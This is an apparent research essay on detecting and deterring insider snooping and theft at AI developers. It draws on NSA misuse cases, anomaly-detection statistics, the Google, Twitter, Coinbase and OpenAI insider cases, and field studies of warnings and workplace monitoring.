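In a September 2013 letter to Senator Charles Grassley, the NSA's inspector general, George Ellard, gave a rare list of confirmed snooping by insiders with powerful access. It covered 12 cases of deliberate misuse of the agency's surveillance systems since 2003. Most involved a current or former partner, and the press called them "LOVEINT", a play on the agency's names for types of intelligence.

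| What the person did | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| Monitored nine phone numbers of foreign women, 1998–2003 | One of the women suspected that he was listening and told a government employee |
| Monitored a foreign girlfriend's phone for about a month in 2003 | He admitted it in 2005 during a polygraph examination before retiring |
| Monitored a number found in her husband's phone, 2004 | She told NSA security |
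| Searched for an ex-girlfriend's six email addresses on his first day with access, 2005 | A log review found it four days later |
| Searched for his wife's communications, 2009 | A log review |
| Looked up a foreign girlfriend's phone records | He reported it before a polygraph examination in 2011 |
| Monitored a foreign boyfriend's phone, 2011 | She reported it during an investigation into something else |

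Four of these seven cases came to light because the person admitted what they had done, two through log reviews, and one because the victim became suspicious. The share of misuse that log reviews catch is unknown, because nobody knows how many cases the agency missed. The speed of discovery varied widely. A log review found the searches on an ex-girlfriend within four days, while the man who monitored nine phone numbers continued for about five years.

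An AI developer would have trouble relying on the other ways of discovering abuse. Two of the admissions were made around the time of polygraph examinations, which US law bars most private employers from using routinely. The woman who became suspicious had a relationship with the man who was monitoring her, and the nurse in Florida got a phone call that made no sense, but a chatbot user would rarely get such a clue.

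## Detecting theft and espionage by staff

Snoopers usually have no work reason to open a record, so a developer can catch many of them by checking each access against a list of accepted reasons. This check can miss someone stealing research for a rival, who may have a good reason for every file they open. They are more likely to be caught through their overall pattern of activity, such as an unusual number of downloads or copies going somewhere new. Behavioural monitoring flags such patterns by comparing a person's activity with their own past activity or their colleagues'.

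### How behavioural monitoring works

A detection system needs records of what staff do. At an AI developer, these might cover logins, building entries, code downloads, uploads to outside websites, storage devices plugged into laptops and requests to use model weights. Departure dates from the personnel office also help. In a 2011 report for Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Division, which studies insider threats, Hanley and Montelibano noted that many insiders who stole intellectual property took at least some of it within 30 days of leaving. They recommended searching departing employees' email logs for large messages to outside addresses.

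The system then works out what is normal for each person. Suppose an engineer downloads code from 4 repositories in a typical week, give or take 2, and this week downloads from 20. A common way to score this is

z = (x − μ) / σ

where x is this week's number, μ (mu) is the usual average and σ (sigma) is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the number normally varies. Here z is (20 − 4) / 2, or 8, which would be extraordinary if nothing about the engineer's work had changed.

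But the engineer's team may have just taken over another product, with members downloading from 18 repositories each, give or take 4. Compared with the team, the engineer scores only 0.5. Many systems therefore use both comparisons. A personal baseline doesn't work for someone who joined last week, and any theft already under way when the baseline was set will be treated as normal. A team baseline keeps flagging anyone whose job differs from their colleagues'.

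The software combines the scores for different activities and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more thieves but also flags more innocent people.

An investigator then looks for an ordinary explanation, such as a new project or a business trip. If there isn't one, the investigator saves copies of the relevant records and brings in the company's lawyers before anyone speaks to the employee. A premature interview gives a guilty employee time to delete files or leave the country.

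### Why most alarms are wrong

The base rate is the share of people who are truly malicious before any alarm sounds. When it is very low, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. The chance that an alarm is right is

P(malicious | alarm) = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

where b is the base rate, d is the share of malicious people the detector flags and f is the share of innocent people it flags by mistake.

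Suppose a developer has 5,000 staff, of whom 2 are malicious, so the base rate b is 0.0004. Suppose also that its detector flags 90% of malicious staff and 1% of innocent ones. On average, it raises 1.8 true alarms (90% of 2) and about 50 false ones (1% of 4,998), so only about 3.5% of its alarms (1.8 of 52) are correct.

That 1% false-alarm rate also has to apply to a specific period. If the detector reassesses staff every week at the same rate, it will raise about 2,600 false alarms a year. A product's advertised false-alarm rate means little unless the seller states the period.

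Nobody outside the developers knows what share of their staff is malicious, and the developers may not know either. If 10 staff were malicious instead of 2, about 15% of the alarms would be correct. Changing the detector, or whom it watches, can affect that percentage more.

| What the developer does | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses one signal (90% detection, 1% false alarms) | 1.8 | 50 | 3.5% |
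| Also requires a second, independent signal of the same quality | 1.6 | 0.5 | 76% |
| Requires a second signal that half of the falsely flagged staff also set off | 1.6 | 25 | 6% |
| Plants decoy files (30% detection, 0.01% false alarms) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 55% |
| Uses one signal on only the 100 people who work with weights, one of them malicious | 0.9 | 1 | 48% |

A second signal helps so much because it rules out 99% of the innocent people the first one flagged and misses only 10% of the guilty. But the signals have to be independent. Late hours and large downloads are not, since a deadline causes both. A large download and an undeclared job at another company are much closer to independent, because ordinary work rarely explains both.

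A decoy is a file that looks valuable but nobody needs for work. In the table's invented figures, a decoy catches fewer than a third of malicious insiders, but more than half of its alarms are correct because honest staff almost never open it. For rare threats, a low false-alarm rate matters more than a high detection rate, at least when investigators' time is the main constraint.

The last row gives an underrated reason for least privilege. Limiting access to weights also shrinks the group that has to be watched closely, so investigators can follow up every alarm. RAND's proposed 100-person limit on access to sealed research servers would help with detection as well as prevention, but it would not help catch the other malicious insider in the example, who works elsewhere in the company.

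### High scores on artificial companies

Real records are as scarce here as in hospitals, so most researchers use artificial data that the CERT Division released with a contractor. *Bridging the Gap* (Glasser and Lindauer, 2013) describes this data, which imitates about a year and a half of logins, emails, web visits, file use and storage device use at an invented company. The makers added malicious employees who follow scripts. In one script, an employee starts visiting job websites, approaches a competitor and copies far more data than before to a portable drive. In another, an angry system administrator steals a supervisor's password and sends an alarming email to the whole company.

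Detectors do well on this data. In 2020, Le, Zincir-Heywood and Heywood reported a system that found up to 85% of malicious insiders while flagging 0.78% of innocent ones. The most widely used version of the data has 70 malicious insiders among 1,000 employees, so about 89% of the system's alarms would be correct. With the same error rates at the developer with 2 malicious insiders among 5,000 staff, about 4% would be correct.

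A later version has only 5 malicious insiders among 4,000 employees, which is more realistic. But finding or missing one insider changes the detection rate by 20 percentage points, so this version is poorly suited to comparing two good detectors.

Language models have made it possible to use the text in these logs as well as the counts. *Audit-LLM* (Song et al., 2024) uses several copies of a model. One breaks the investigation into smaller questions, another writes small programs to answer them from the logs, and two more reach separate verdicts and then debate until they agree. *DMFI* (Kong et al., 2025) trains one model on the content of emails and web pages and another on the sequence of actions, then combines their outputs. Both papers report better results on the CERT data than earlier methods.

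These improvements are hard to interpret because earlier methods had little room left to improve. Yu and colleagues found in 2025 that existing detectors averaged an F1 score of 0.99 out of 1 on the CERT data, but 0.83 on logs from their simulation, *Chimera*. It uses language models to play the employees of a technology company, a financial firm and a medical institution, who do ordinary work together while some of them carry out one of 15 kinds of attack. Like the CERT data, these logs are artificial, so detecting attacks at a real company could easily be harder still.

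The scripts are probably the main problem, since a detector can learn them and a real thief won't follow them. Real companies also reorganise, buy new software and send people to conferences, and each of these changes what normal activity looks like.

The closest thing to a realistic test was reported in 2013 by Senator and colleagues, who used two months of real activity by about 5,500 users at a large company. A separate team had inserted malicious behaviour into the data. The detection software tracked more than 100 features of roughly 5.5 million actions a day. Of the 50 days of individual users' activity that it rated most suspicious, up to 65 times as many were malicious as would be expected in a random selection.

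That would save investigators a great deal of time. But if only 1 in 2,500 cases is malicious, as in the example with 5,000 staff, a selection 65 times richer in malicious cases is still only 2.6% malicious. Behavioural monitoring is best used to decide where to look first, and employers should never punish anyone based on the score alone.

### What exposed insiders in real cases

Four cases at technology companies are documented well enough to compare what exposed the insider and how long it took. Only two of the people involved, one at Google and one at Twitter, have been convicted at trial.

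| Company | Start of the known or alleged misuse | What exposed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | May 2022 | An alert about an upload, then news of the employee's own company | About 19 months until the full extent was clear |
| Twitter | Main access to accounts from May 2015 | Reportedly a warning from intelligence officials | About 6 months |
| Coinbase | December 2024 | Monitoring of support staff, then a ransom demand | Over 4 months until the full extent was clear |
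| OpenAI | Recorder installed about 28 September 2026 | A physical search of the room | 2 days |

The table leaves out every insider whom nobody caught, so the typical delay could be much longer.

#### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding was a software engineer who worked on Google's AI supercomputers. Prosecutors charged him in 2024, and NBC Bay Area's *Ex-Google engineer in the Bay Area charged with stealing AI trade secrets* reported that he was accused of secretly working with two companies based in China. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison.

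Ding copied confidential files to a personal account for about a year, starting in May 2022. During that time he discussed a senior job with one Chinese company and then founded another. According to the indictment, Google noticed in December 2023 that he had uploaded more files. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files.

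Later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. It cut off his access, searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads. Badge records also showed him entering a US office on days when he was in China, and security video helped explain the mismatch.

The first alert was therefore correct, but Google appears to have treated it as a single incident. Searching a year or two of an employee's past uploads is little work given the potential loss, and should be routine after any confirmed transfer of secrets to a personal account. The case also shows the value of independent signals, since an upload or a side business alone has many innocent explanations, but the two together were enough for Google to review the employee's earlier uploads.

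Ding resigned in late December 2023, about 19 months after he started copying files, so monitoring staff only after they resign would have been far too late.

The US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* later announced the indictment of three engineers. They allegedly took trade secrets from Google and other companies and transferred confidential data to places including Iran.

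#### Saudi Arabia's agents at Twitter

The Twitter case involved user information, which is closer to what a state might want from a chatbot company. Ahmad Abouammo, who managed Twitter's partnerships with media organisations in the Middle East, accepted a luxury watch and several hundred thousand dollars linked to a Saudi official, and looked up information about critics of the Saudi government. The US Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Found Guilty of Acting as an Agent* describes this as a bribery scheme to monitor users and pass on their information.

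A jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo of acting as a foreign agent, conspiracy, money laundering, falsifying records and one count of wire fraud, and acquitted him of five other wire fraud counts, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. The department's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison* says the information could be used to identify and locate users.

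Prosecutors allege that a second employee, Ali Alzabarah, accessed the data of more than 6,000 accounts between May and November 2015, including some that the Saudi authorities had asked Twitter about. He was an engineer who kept the site running, and his job gave him no reason to look up individual users. He has not stood trial.

The New York Times reported in 2018 that Twitter learned of the problem in late 2015, when Western intelligence officials warned it that Saudi Arabia was grooming Alzabarah. As in the Florida hospital case, counting the accounts each person opened should have revealed the alleged activity months earlier. Better still, Twitter could have denied engineers in that job access to the data.

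Twitter confronted Alzabarah in December 2015, put him on leave and had him escorted from the building. He flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. Twitter protected its users by cutting off his access, but US prosecutors have never been able to bring him to court.

#### Bribed support staff at Coinbase

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, said in May 2025 that criminals had bribed support workers outside the United States to copy customers' details. The criminals wanted to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into handing over their money. The breach affected 69,461 people, and Coinbase estimated the cost at $180 million to $400 million.

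On 11 May, Coinbase received an email demanding money for not publishing data. It told investors that its monitoring had caught support staff opening data without a business need in the previous months, and that it had dismissed those involved. It did not learn that these cases were part of one campaign until it received the email. The breach had begun in late December, according to a filing with the state of Maine.

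Monitoring detected individuals reasonably well here but was bad at detecting the campaign, because each dismissed worker could look like an isolated case. When several people at the same contractor break the same rule within weeks of each other, an investigator should ask who is paying them. AI developers also rely on outside workers who handle users' conversations, so this may be the most relevant of the four cases for protecting user data.

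#### The recorder at OpenAI

In the OpenAI case, prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined the company in July 2025, of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The US Department of Justice says he had no authority to enter the room or attend meetings there. He faces one charge of intercepting or trying to intercept conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. The charge does not allege that he misused computer access to steal files. The case has not gone to trial.

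OpenAI has a team that searches its offices for listening devices. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the team found a recorder during a sweep on 30 September. It was plugged into the back of a television and had probably been there for two days. OpenAI said in a statement that it used its own models to understand the device and work out where it came from, and that this helped it identify the employee accused of planting it (printed in full in Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office*, 2026). The company hasn't explained what the models did, so it is hard to tell how much they added to security video and ordinary detective work.

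There may have been warning signs before the sweep. The complaint alleges that the engineer asked an internal AI tool about meeting rooms, their calendars, and where executives and outside partners met. He allegedly asked these questions from 17 August to 16 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which cites the BBC. Security cameras also recorded him near the room on ten days in September, according to Gioino's *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (2026). Gioino asked OpenAI whether the questions had raised an alert before the sweep, but the company had not replied by publication.

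The pattern in these events is easier to see in hindsight. In August, a question about where partners usually meet would have looked like one from a new employee or someone planning an event, and walking past a conference room is routine. Repeated questions about executive meetings, together with time spent near a room the person can't enter, would be a better signal. But the developer would have had to think of that combination beforehand and link its building cameras with its AI tool.

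After finding the recorder, OpenAI worked with the FBI on when to dismiss the engineer. It restricted his access to its systems and parts of its offices, took back his equipment and put him on leave. Even so, he allegedly entered the conference room again on 5 October, which Forlini calls a continued breakdown in security. By then a camera was in place, and it filmed him looking behind the television. Security staff found a second recorder in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building that day.

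The FBI arrested the engineer on 9 October. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports prosecutors' claim that he had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. If that is right, coordinating early with the FBI may have kept him from leaving before he could be arrested, as the suspect in Twitter's case did.

It is unclear how much information, if any, the recorder captured. The FBI agent said in an affidavit that nobody could recover or decrypt any files from a copy of the recorder's memory card. OpenAI said in October that it had no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors have since said that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026). Both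 statements could be true, because many of a company's confidential files contain no model weights, source code or customer data.

A Saudi royal had also tried to recruit the engineer for a new AI venture, according to AsiaOne, but the charge does not accuse him of working for Saudi Arabia. On 24 November a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said, as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that the defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not finished.

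The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, arguing that his ties to Saudi Arabia gave him a reason to flee. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a hearing was set for 3 December.

### Using AI to monitor staff

Older monitoring tools mostly count events, such as an engineer uploading 300 files, and can't distinguish personal photos from the design of an unreleased model. A language model can read the files, the engineer's project plan and the manager's message requesting the upload. It can also search staff's questions to internal AI tools, which show what someone is looking for more directly than a list of opened files does.

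The most promising use of a model is probably checking alarms that simpler software has raised. The example with 5,000 staff produced 50 false alarms and 1.8 true ones. If a model correctly cleared 80% of the innocent people and wrongly cleared 10% of the guilty, investigators would have about 12 cases left, 14% of them real. The 80% and 10% are invented, and no AI developer has published its own figures. Most of the remaining alarms would still be false, but a small team could investigate 12 cases properly.

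A model could also compare cases that different investigators closed months apart, which might have helped Coinbase recognize that the cases behind its dismissals were part of one campaign. People tend to put off searching old case files for connections because the work is tedious.

A model that reads text can make new kinds of error. It may treat a joke about selling secrets as serious, or misread someone who writes in a second language. It can also produce a fluent, detailed explanation for a false suspicion, which an investigator may find harder to dismiss than a bare score. Investigators should therefore see the original records before the model's assessment. A developer can measure the model's error rate by mixing in cases with known answers, including innocent ones.

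Nationality needs particular care. After the cases at Twitter and OpenAI, a model or a manager might start to flag staff for being Saudi. If 500 of the 5,000 staff came from countries known for espionage, and both malicious insiders were among them, 498 of the 500 would still be innocent. Flagging by nationality would also have missed Abouammo, a US citizen.

The more a monitoring model can read, the more it intrudes on staff privacy. Software that counts uploads reveals little about anyone's life, but a model that reads all of the company's messages will come across illnesses, divorces, job searches and complaints about the boss. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, a 2017 case about an engineer whose employer had read his private messages at work, the European Court of Human Rights said that judges should consider whether the employer gave notice and had good reasons, how far the monitoring went,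 and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. The EU's AI Act classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour as high-risk.

A developer can limit this monitoring by having the model read messages only after a simpler signal has raised an alarm, and only for staff who can reach weights or other valuable secrets. This would miss some insiders whose activity counts look normal. That seems acceptable, since reading everyone's messages would produce more false alarms than investigators could handle.

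AI developers that run popular chatbots may also be tempted to search their users' conversations when they suspect an employee, an option most employers don't have. Those users may include the employee's family. In the OpenAI case, prosecutors quote questions about building a recorder that were sent from a chatbot account linked to the engineer's wife, though they have not named the chatbot. Without strict limits, a programme meant to catch insiders could give staff a reason to read users' private conversations. The developer should require a court order, or at least approval from someone outside the security team, before such a search, and log the search like any other access to user data.

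The monitoring team needs oversight too. Its members can see what everyone else is doing, and whoever writes the monitoring model's instructions can exempt people from its checks. Two people should have to approve any change to those instructions, and another group should review alarms about the team.

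## Warnings, sanctions and visible monitoring

When a log review finds improper access, the employer has to decide what to tell the person responsible, and how soon. The cheapest option is to send an email the same night. Jiang and colleagues tested this at a large US academic medical centre, and their result is probably the best direct evidence that any measure reduces snooping, though it is easy to overrate.

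### One email to half of 444 staff

Between January and July 2018, the hospital's monitoring software flagged 444 medical staff for opening a patient's record without permission when they weren't treating that patient. The hospital picked 219 of them at random and emailed them that night. The email said they had opened a record without a known work reason and that unauthorised access violates privacy. The other 225 got no email. The hospital then counted how often each person opened records without permission again before the end of July.

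| | Emailed | Not emailed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 219 | 225 |
| Staff who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat accesses | 4 | 326 |
| Repeat accesses to the same patient's record | 4 | 313 |
| Repeat accesses to a different patient's record | 0 | 13 |

Staff who got the email were 95% less likely to reoffend than those who didn't. Unwarned staff who reoffended did so an average of between three and four times each. The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so that punishment wouldn't affect the comparison. The email therefore worked without actual punishment, but staff presumably didn't know discipline was on hold, and many probably expected further consequences.

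Nearly all the repeat accesses by unwarned staff involved the same patient as before. The typical repeat offender was apparently checking on one person, perhaps a sick colleague or a relative waiting for test results, and the email stopped this. That is worthwhile, because someone who reads an ex-partner's file every week does more harm than someone who reads it once, but the effect is narrower than "95% effective" suggests.

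The evidence that a warning also protects other patients rests on only 13 accesses, all by unwarned staff. Jiang and colleagues don't say how many people made them. The probability that all of those people would be in the unwarned group by chance is less than 1 in 5,000 if there were 13 of them, but about 1 in 8 if there were only three.

The email may have informed people as much as it frightened them. The hospital banned staff from opening the records of relatives, friends and co-workers without written permission, but a nurse whose mother asks her to check a result could easily think that was allowed. People who didn't know the rule will usually stop once they hear about it, while those who already knew it will stop only if the risk now looks too high. The trial can't separate these effects, which matters to an AI developer whose staff have all had privacy training.

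The trial can't show whether warnings prevent first offences, because everyone in it had already snooped once. Its result doesn't apply to theft either, since a warning the same night is too late once someone has copied a file. The 2% reoffending figure covers periods ranging from almost seven months for staff flagged in January to a few days for those flagged in late July, so it is not a yearly rate.

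#### Oddities in the paper

Jiang and colleagues call their trial "nonrandomized", although they write that the hospital selected staff for the email at random. The trial was registered as randomised, according to the copy of the registration in MedPath's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*. The paper doesn't explain how the hospital selected staff, and it doesn't compare the two groups' jobs and seniority, so readers can't check whether the groups were alike. But a modest imbalance couldn't produce a gap between 2% and 40%.

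The methods section also describes a statistical test comparing the unreimbursed Medicaid costs of non-profit and for-profit hospitals, which is unrelated to emails or snooping and was almost certainly left over from a different study. This suggests that nobody proofread the paper closely. However, its main figures, averages of 1.02 accesses for warned staff and 2.45 for unwarned staff, are consistent with the counts in the table.

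The conflict of interest is a better reason for caution. Nick Culbertson, one of the three authors, was chief executive and co-founder of Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records and is registered as the trial's lead sponsor. Protenus (2022) publicised the 95% figure the day after the paper came out. An effect this large is probably real, but the evidence comes from one hospital and a company with a financial interest in the result, so independent researchers should repeat the trial.

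### Certainty, severity and speed

Deterrence theory, which comes from criminology, treats an offence as a choice. People compare what they would gain with what they might lose, and hold back if the likely loss is bigger. The loss depends on how certain, severe and swift the punishment is.

People seem to respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity, although in theory, as in the audit games, harsher punishment can make up for less certain punishment. Kuo, Talley and Cheng (2019), in *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, cite a meta-analysis by Pratt and others that found this pattern for crime in general and especially for white-collar offences such as fraud and tax violations. Results from information security research are more mixed, and few studies of any kind have examined how quickly punishment follows an offence.

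In 2015, Kuo and colleagues surveyed 303 staff at a large Taiwanese hospital. Staff rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed with statements about punishment, computer monitoring and their own intention to follow the privacy rules for patient records. An increase of one standard deviation in the perceived certainty of punishment went with an increase of 0.36 standard deviations in the intention to comply. The figure for the perceived severity of punishment was 0.16. The belief that the hospital monitored computer use had the strongest link with intention, at 0.41, and the link between certainty and intention was weaker among staff who felt closely watched.

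This fits the theory, but the survey is weak evidence about snooping. It measured what people said they intended to do, and few employees will admit on their hospital's questionnaire, even an anonymous one, that they plan to break the rules. The questionnaires also went only to departments willing to take part.

The survey also hardly separated severity from certainty. Kuo and colleagues' example of a severity question is whether the hospital disciplines staff who break privacy rules, and their example of a certainty question is whether the respondent would be penalised for breaking them. These are nearly the same question, and neither is about how harsh the penalty is.

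The email trial fits the theory rather well. An employee who opens a neighbour's record and hears nothing has good reason to conclude that nobody checks. After the email, someone seems almost certain to notice a second look at that record, so the punishment doesn't have to be severe to deter them.

The same trial suggests that a warning can be delayed by a few days and still keep most of its benefit. Only 88 of the 326 repeat accesses (27%) came within ten days of the first access. If a warning sent ten days late had worked equally well from then on, it could still have prevented almost three-quarters of them. A privacy office could therefore use those few days to check the facts before accusing anyone.

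Severe penalties can even make punishment less certain. If dismissal is the only penalty, a manager who would lose a good engineer has a reason to ignore a violation, as a supervisor at Ring initially did. A written scale of penalties is easier to apply every time if it starts with a warning and retraining for one curious look and reserves dismissal for repeated, targeted or paid snooping. The developer can also tell staff each quarter how many cases it found and what happened, without naming anyone, because enforcement can't deter people who never hear about it.

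Some people will abuse their access despite warnings, sanctions and monitoring. The NSA's log reviews did not deter one employee from running searches on an ex-girlfriend. The searches were discovered within four days, and he was demoted and lost half his pay for two months.

Deterrence also does little about mistakes, because the person isn't choosing to do anything wrong. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* describes an eight-month randomised trial with 19,500 employees of the university's health system, in which training did little to stop staff from falling for fake emails. An AI developer should expect similarly weak results from reminders meant to stop careless staff from pasting company code into outside services.

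### Restaurants that told waiters about the software

The hospital warned people individually after catching them. An employer can also let all staff know that it monitors them. The best field evidence on this comes from American restaurants.

*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied 392 restaurants in five chains that installed software to detect theft by waiters and bartenders. A waiter might, for example, cancel a sale in the computer after the customer had paid cash, and keep the money. The software searched for such patterns and sent the manager a weekly report naming the suspected employees. It reported only the most blatant cases, because a false accusation is damaging.

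The restaurants got the software at different times, depending on when the supplier's installation team could reach them, not on how much theft they had. Pierce and colleagues could therefore compare restaurants that had it with similar ones still waiting for it. The supplier also ran the software on sales data from before monitoring began, which showed how much theft it would have flagged then.

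Flagged theft fell by 22%, or about $24 a week per restaurant. The drop grew from $7 a week in the first month to $48 in the third, so it wasn't a brief reaction to something new. Revenue rose by about $2,975 a week, or 7%, more than a hundred times the fall in flagged theft. Either the waiters had been stealing far more than the software detected, or those who could no longer steal worked harder for tips.

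Few managers fired anyone. Replacing a waiter takes time and money, and some restaurants would have had to replace a large part of their staff. Most managers seem to have announced the software or let staff find out about it. The fall in theft came from existing staff changing their behaviour, and the published version of *Cleaning House* attributes the results mainly to this rather than to staff turnover. Known thieves were more likely to leave, but usually not soon after a report, which suggests that they quit when stealing was no longer profitable.

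This result is encouraging for an AI developer that wants to reduce snooping, because snooping resembles casual theft by waiters. In both cases, many people do it occasionally, for small gains, assuming that nobody checks. The study has little bearing on an engineer who plans to copy a model once and leave. Waiters could also replace the lost income honestly, but a developer can't offer a curious employee any substitute for reading an ex-partner's conversations.

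Two other field experiments had more mixed results. Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation and Management*, worked with a US telemarketing company whose staff phoned people to ask for donations and sometimes reported pledges that nobody had made. When the company checked fewer pledges, many staff cheated more, but many others didn't change. Those who cheated more tended to think the company treated them badly.

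In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, researchers hired students to identify euro coins and checked some of the students' work for mistakes. About 10% of the students stole coins, whether or not their work was checked. Monitored students were also less punctual, which the researchers interpret as retaliation for being distrusted. The checks were for mistakes, not theft, so it isn't surprising that they didn't reduce theft. Similarly, a developer shouldn't expect to discourage snooping by monitoring how fast its investigators close cases.

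### Monitoring that makes people break more rules

Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2023) argue in *Stripped of agency* that monitoring can cause the behaviour it is meant to prevent. In their account, people who feel watched hand responsibility for their conduct to whoever is watching, and then feel less bound by their own standards.

Harvard Business Review's *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (2022) describes two of the studies behind this. In a survey of more than 100 US employees, those whose employers monitored them admitted to more rule-breaking, including unapproved breaks and theft of office equipment. The survey can't show which came first, since employers with more misconduct have more reason to monitor. To address that problem, the researchers ran an experiment with another 200 employees. They told half of them that they would work under electronic surveillance,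 then gave everyone a chance to cheat. The monitored half cheated more, though the effect was weaker among people who felt their employer treated them fairly.

Across the wider literature, monitoring has only a small link with counterproductive behaviour, a category that includes wasting time online as well as serious misconduct. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, combined 11 samples with about 2,800 people and found a correlation of 0.09, which means monitoring accounts for less than 1% of the variation in behaviour. Ten of the samples came from field studies, which mostly compared people who were already monitored with people who weren't, so it is again unclear which caused which. The studies also relied on employees' reports about themselves or their colleagues. Bhave (2014), in *The Invisible Eye*,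 found no significant link between supervisors' use of monitoring and rule-breaking at two call centres.

These results can be reconciled with the restaurant study because much of the monitoring was of a different kind. The restaurant software searched for a few specific acts that every waiter knew were theft, and it identified the person responsible. Much of the monitoring in Siegel and colleagues' sources covers how people do their ordinary work, such as how long they spend on a call. An honest call-centre worker may feel constantly watched under such monitoring, while an honest waiter loses nothing when the restaurant checks cancelled sales.

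The stated purpose of monitoring also seems to matter. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) drew on 73 samples with more than 17,000 people. It sorted the studies that had an unmonitored comparison group by the reason employers or experimenters gave for monitoring.

| Reason given | Correlation with attitudes to work | With task performance | With stress |
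|---|---|---|---|
| Judging performance or preventing losses | −0.20 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Safety, legal or administrative records | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.27 | −0.05 | 0.19 |

Some of these figures rest on only three or four studies, and the two for attitudes and performance when no reason was stated could be due to chance. Ravid and colleagues also give no separate figure for rule-breaking. But people seem to find monitoring stressful whatever the reason for it, so an employer should monitor only where it brings some benefit. In studies that compared kinds of monitoring directly, people had better attitudes when the employer was open about it and intruded less.

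For an AI developer, logging who opens users' conversations resembles the restaurant software, because it covers one sensitive act and the developer can explain the reason in a sentence. Recording every keystroke is closer to the monitoring that causes resentment, and the company would learn little about snooping from it. A developer should expect visible monitoring to work best on curious staff who want to keep their jobs, and to do almost nothing to deter a recruited spy, who already assumes that someone is watching.

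### Letting people see who opened their records

An employer can also show the access log to the people whose data was opened. Estonians can see on a national health portal who has opened their medical records, and a separate government tool lists public bodies that have looked up their personal data. Norwegians can use their health portal, Helsenorge, to see who has opened their national summary record and, at many hospitals, their hospital record.

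Letting patients see who opened their files adds a reviewer who knows things the hospital doesn't. For example, a privacy officer sees that a nurse named Kari opened a file, but the patient also knows that Kari is her ex-husband's new partner. Kari knows the patient may see her name that night, which is likely to worry her more than an auditor who probably won't reach her entry.

No trial comparable to the email trial appears to have measured whether snooping falls when people can see the log. A visible log exposes cases that would once have stayed hidden, so complaints could rise even if snooping fell. If hospitals open their logs to patients on different dates, researchers could compare hospitals that have done so with those that haven't yet, as Pierce and colleagues did with restaurants. They could use the hospitals' own access logs to measure snooping.

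No large AI developer appears to show ordinary chatbot users when its staff have accessed their data. Google comes closest with Access Transparency, a feature that gives business customers of its cloud division a log of what Google's staff did with their content, when and why, including any support case number. The log gives the staff member's location but not their name. Consumers get no such log for Gemini, although they type far more personal things into it.

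Telling users when staff have read their conversations is harder for a chatbot company than for a hospital, because disclosing an abuse investigation could warn someone who is planning an attack, and some court orders forbid the company to tell the user. In the earlier example, staff open 12,000 conversations a week, 6,650 of them for abuse reports or legal orders. The company would have to wait to tell those users until the case closed or the order allowed disclosure. It could disclose the other 5,350 immediately, but would be tempted to leave out the 250 with no recorded reason, which users most need to see.

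Naming staff is risky too, because an angry user whose account was closed might retaliate against the investigator. The log could show only a role and a reason, such as "support agent, your request of 3 May". But the user could then no longer recognise an ex-partner, and the log would lose the main advantage of the Norwegian system. The company could also let users submit a name and ask whether that person has opened their conversations. A privacy officer would check and answer yes or no. This helps only people who already suspect someone, but a user with a former partner or hostile relative at the company will usually know that they work there.

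A page that nobody visits won't deter anyone, so the company should also notify users when someone opens their conversation. Even if only a modest number of users read the notices, staff would face a risk of detection that they can't predict.

### A same-day question at an AI developer

A developer can easily copy the hospital's email, but it should ask for an explanation before making an accusation. Every flagged access in the trial turned out to be improper, so an accusing message did no harm to innocent people. In the example, most of the 250 unexplained conversations would probably just lack paperwork.

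The message could read: "You opened conversation 48213 at 14:03 today. We couldn't match this to a case. What was the reason?" It should also state that a reviewer may check the answer and that reading conversations without a work reason breaks company rules. An honest engineer who forgot to record a ticket number can supply it in half a minute, while a snooper learns that someone noticed and must either admit it or lie in writing.

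Software can check a case number against the list of cases as soon as someone submits it. A reviewer should read any other answer, because the Norwegian hospitals found that people quickly start using stock phrases. Anyone who doesn't answer within two working days could lose access to conversations until they do.

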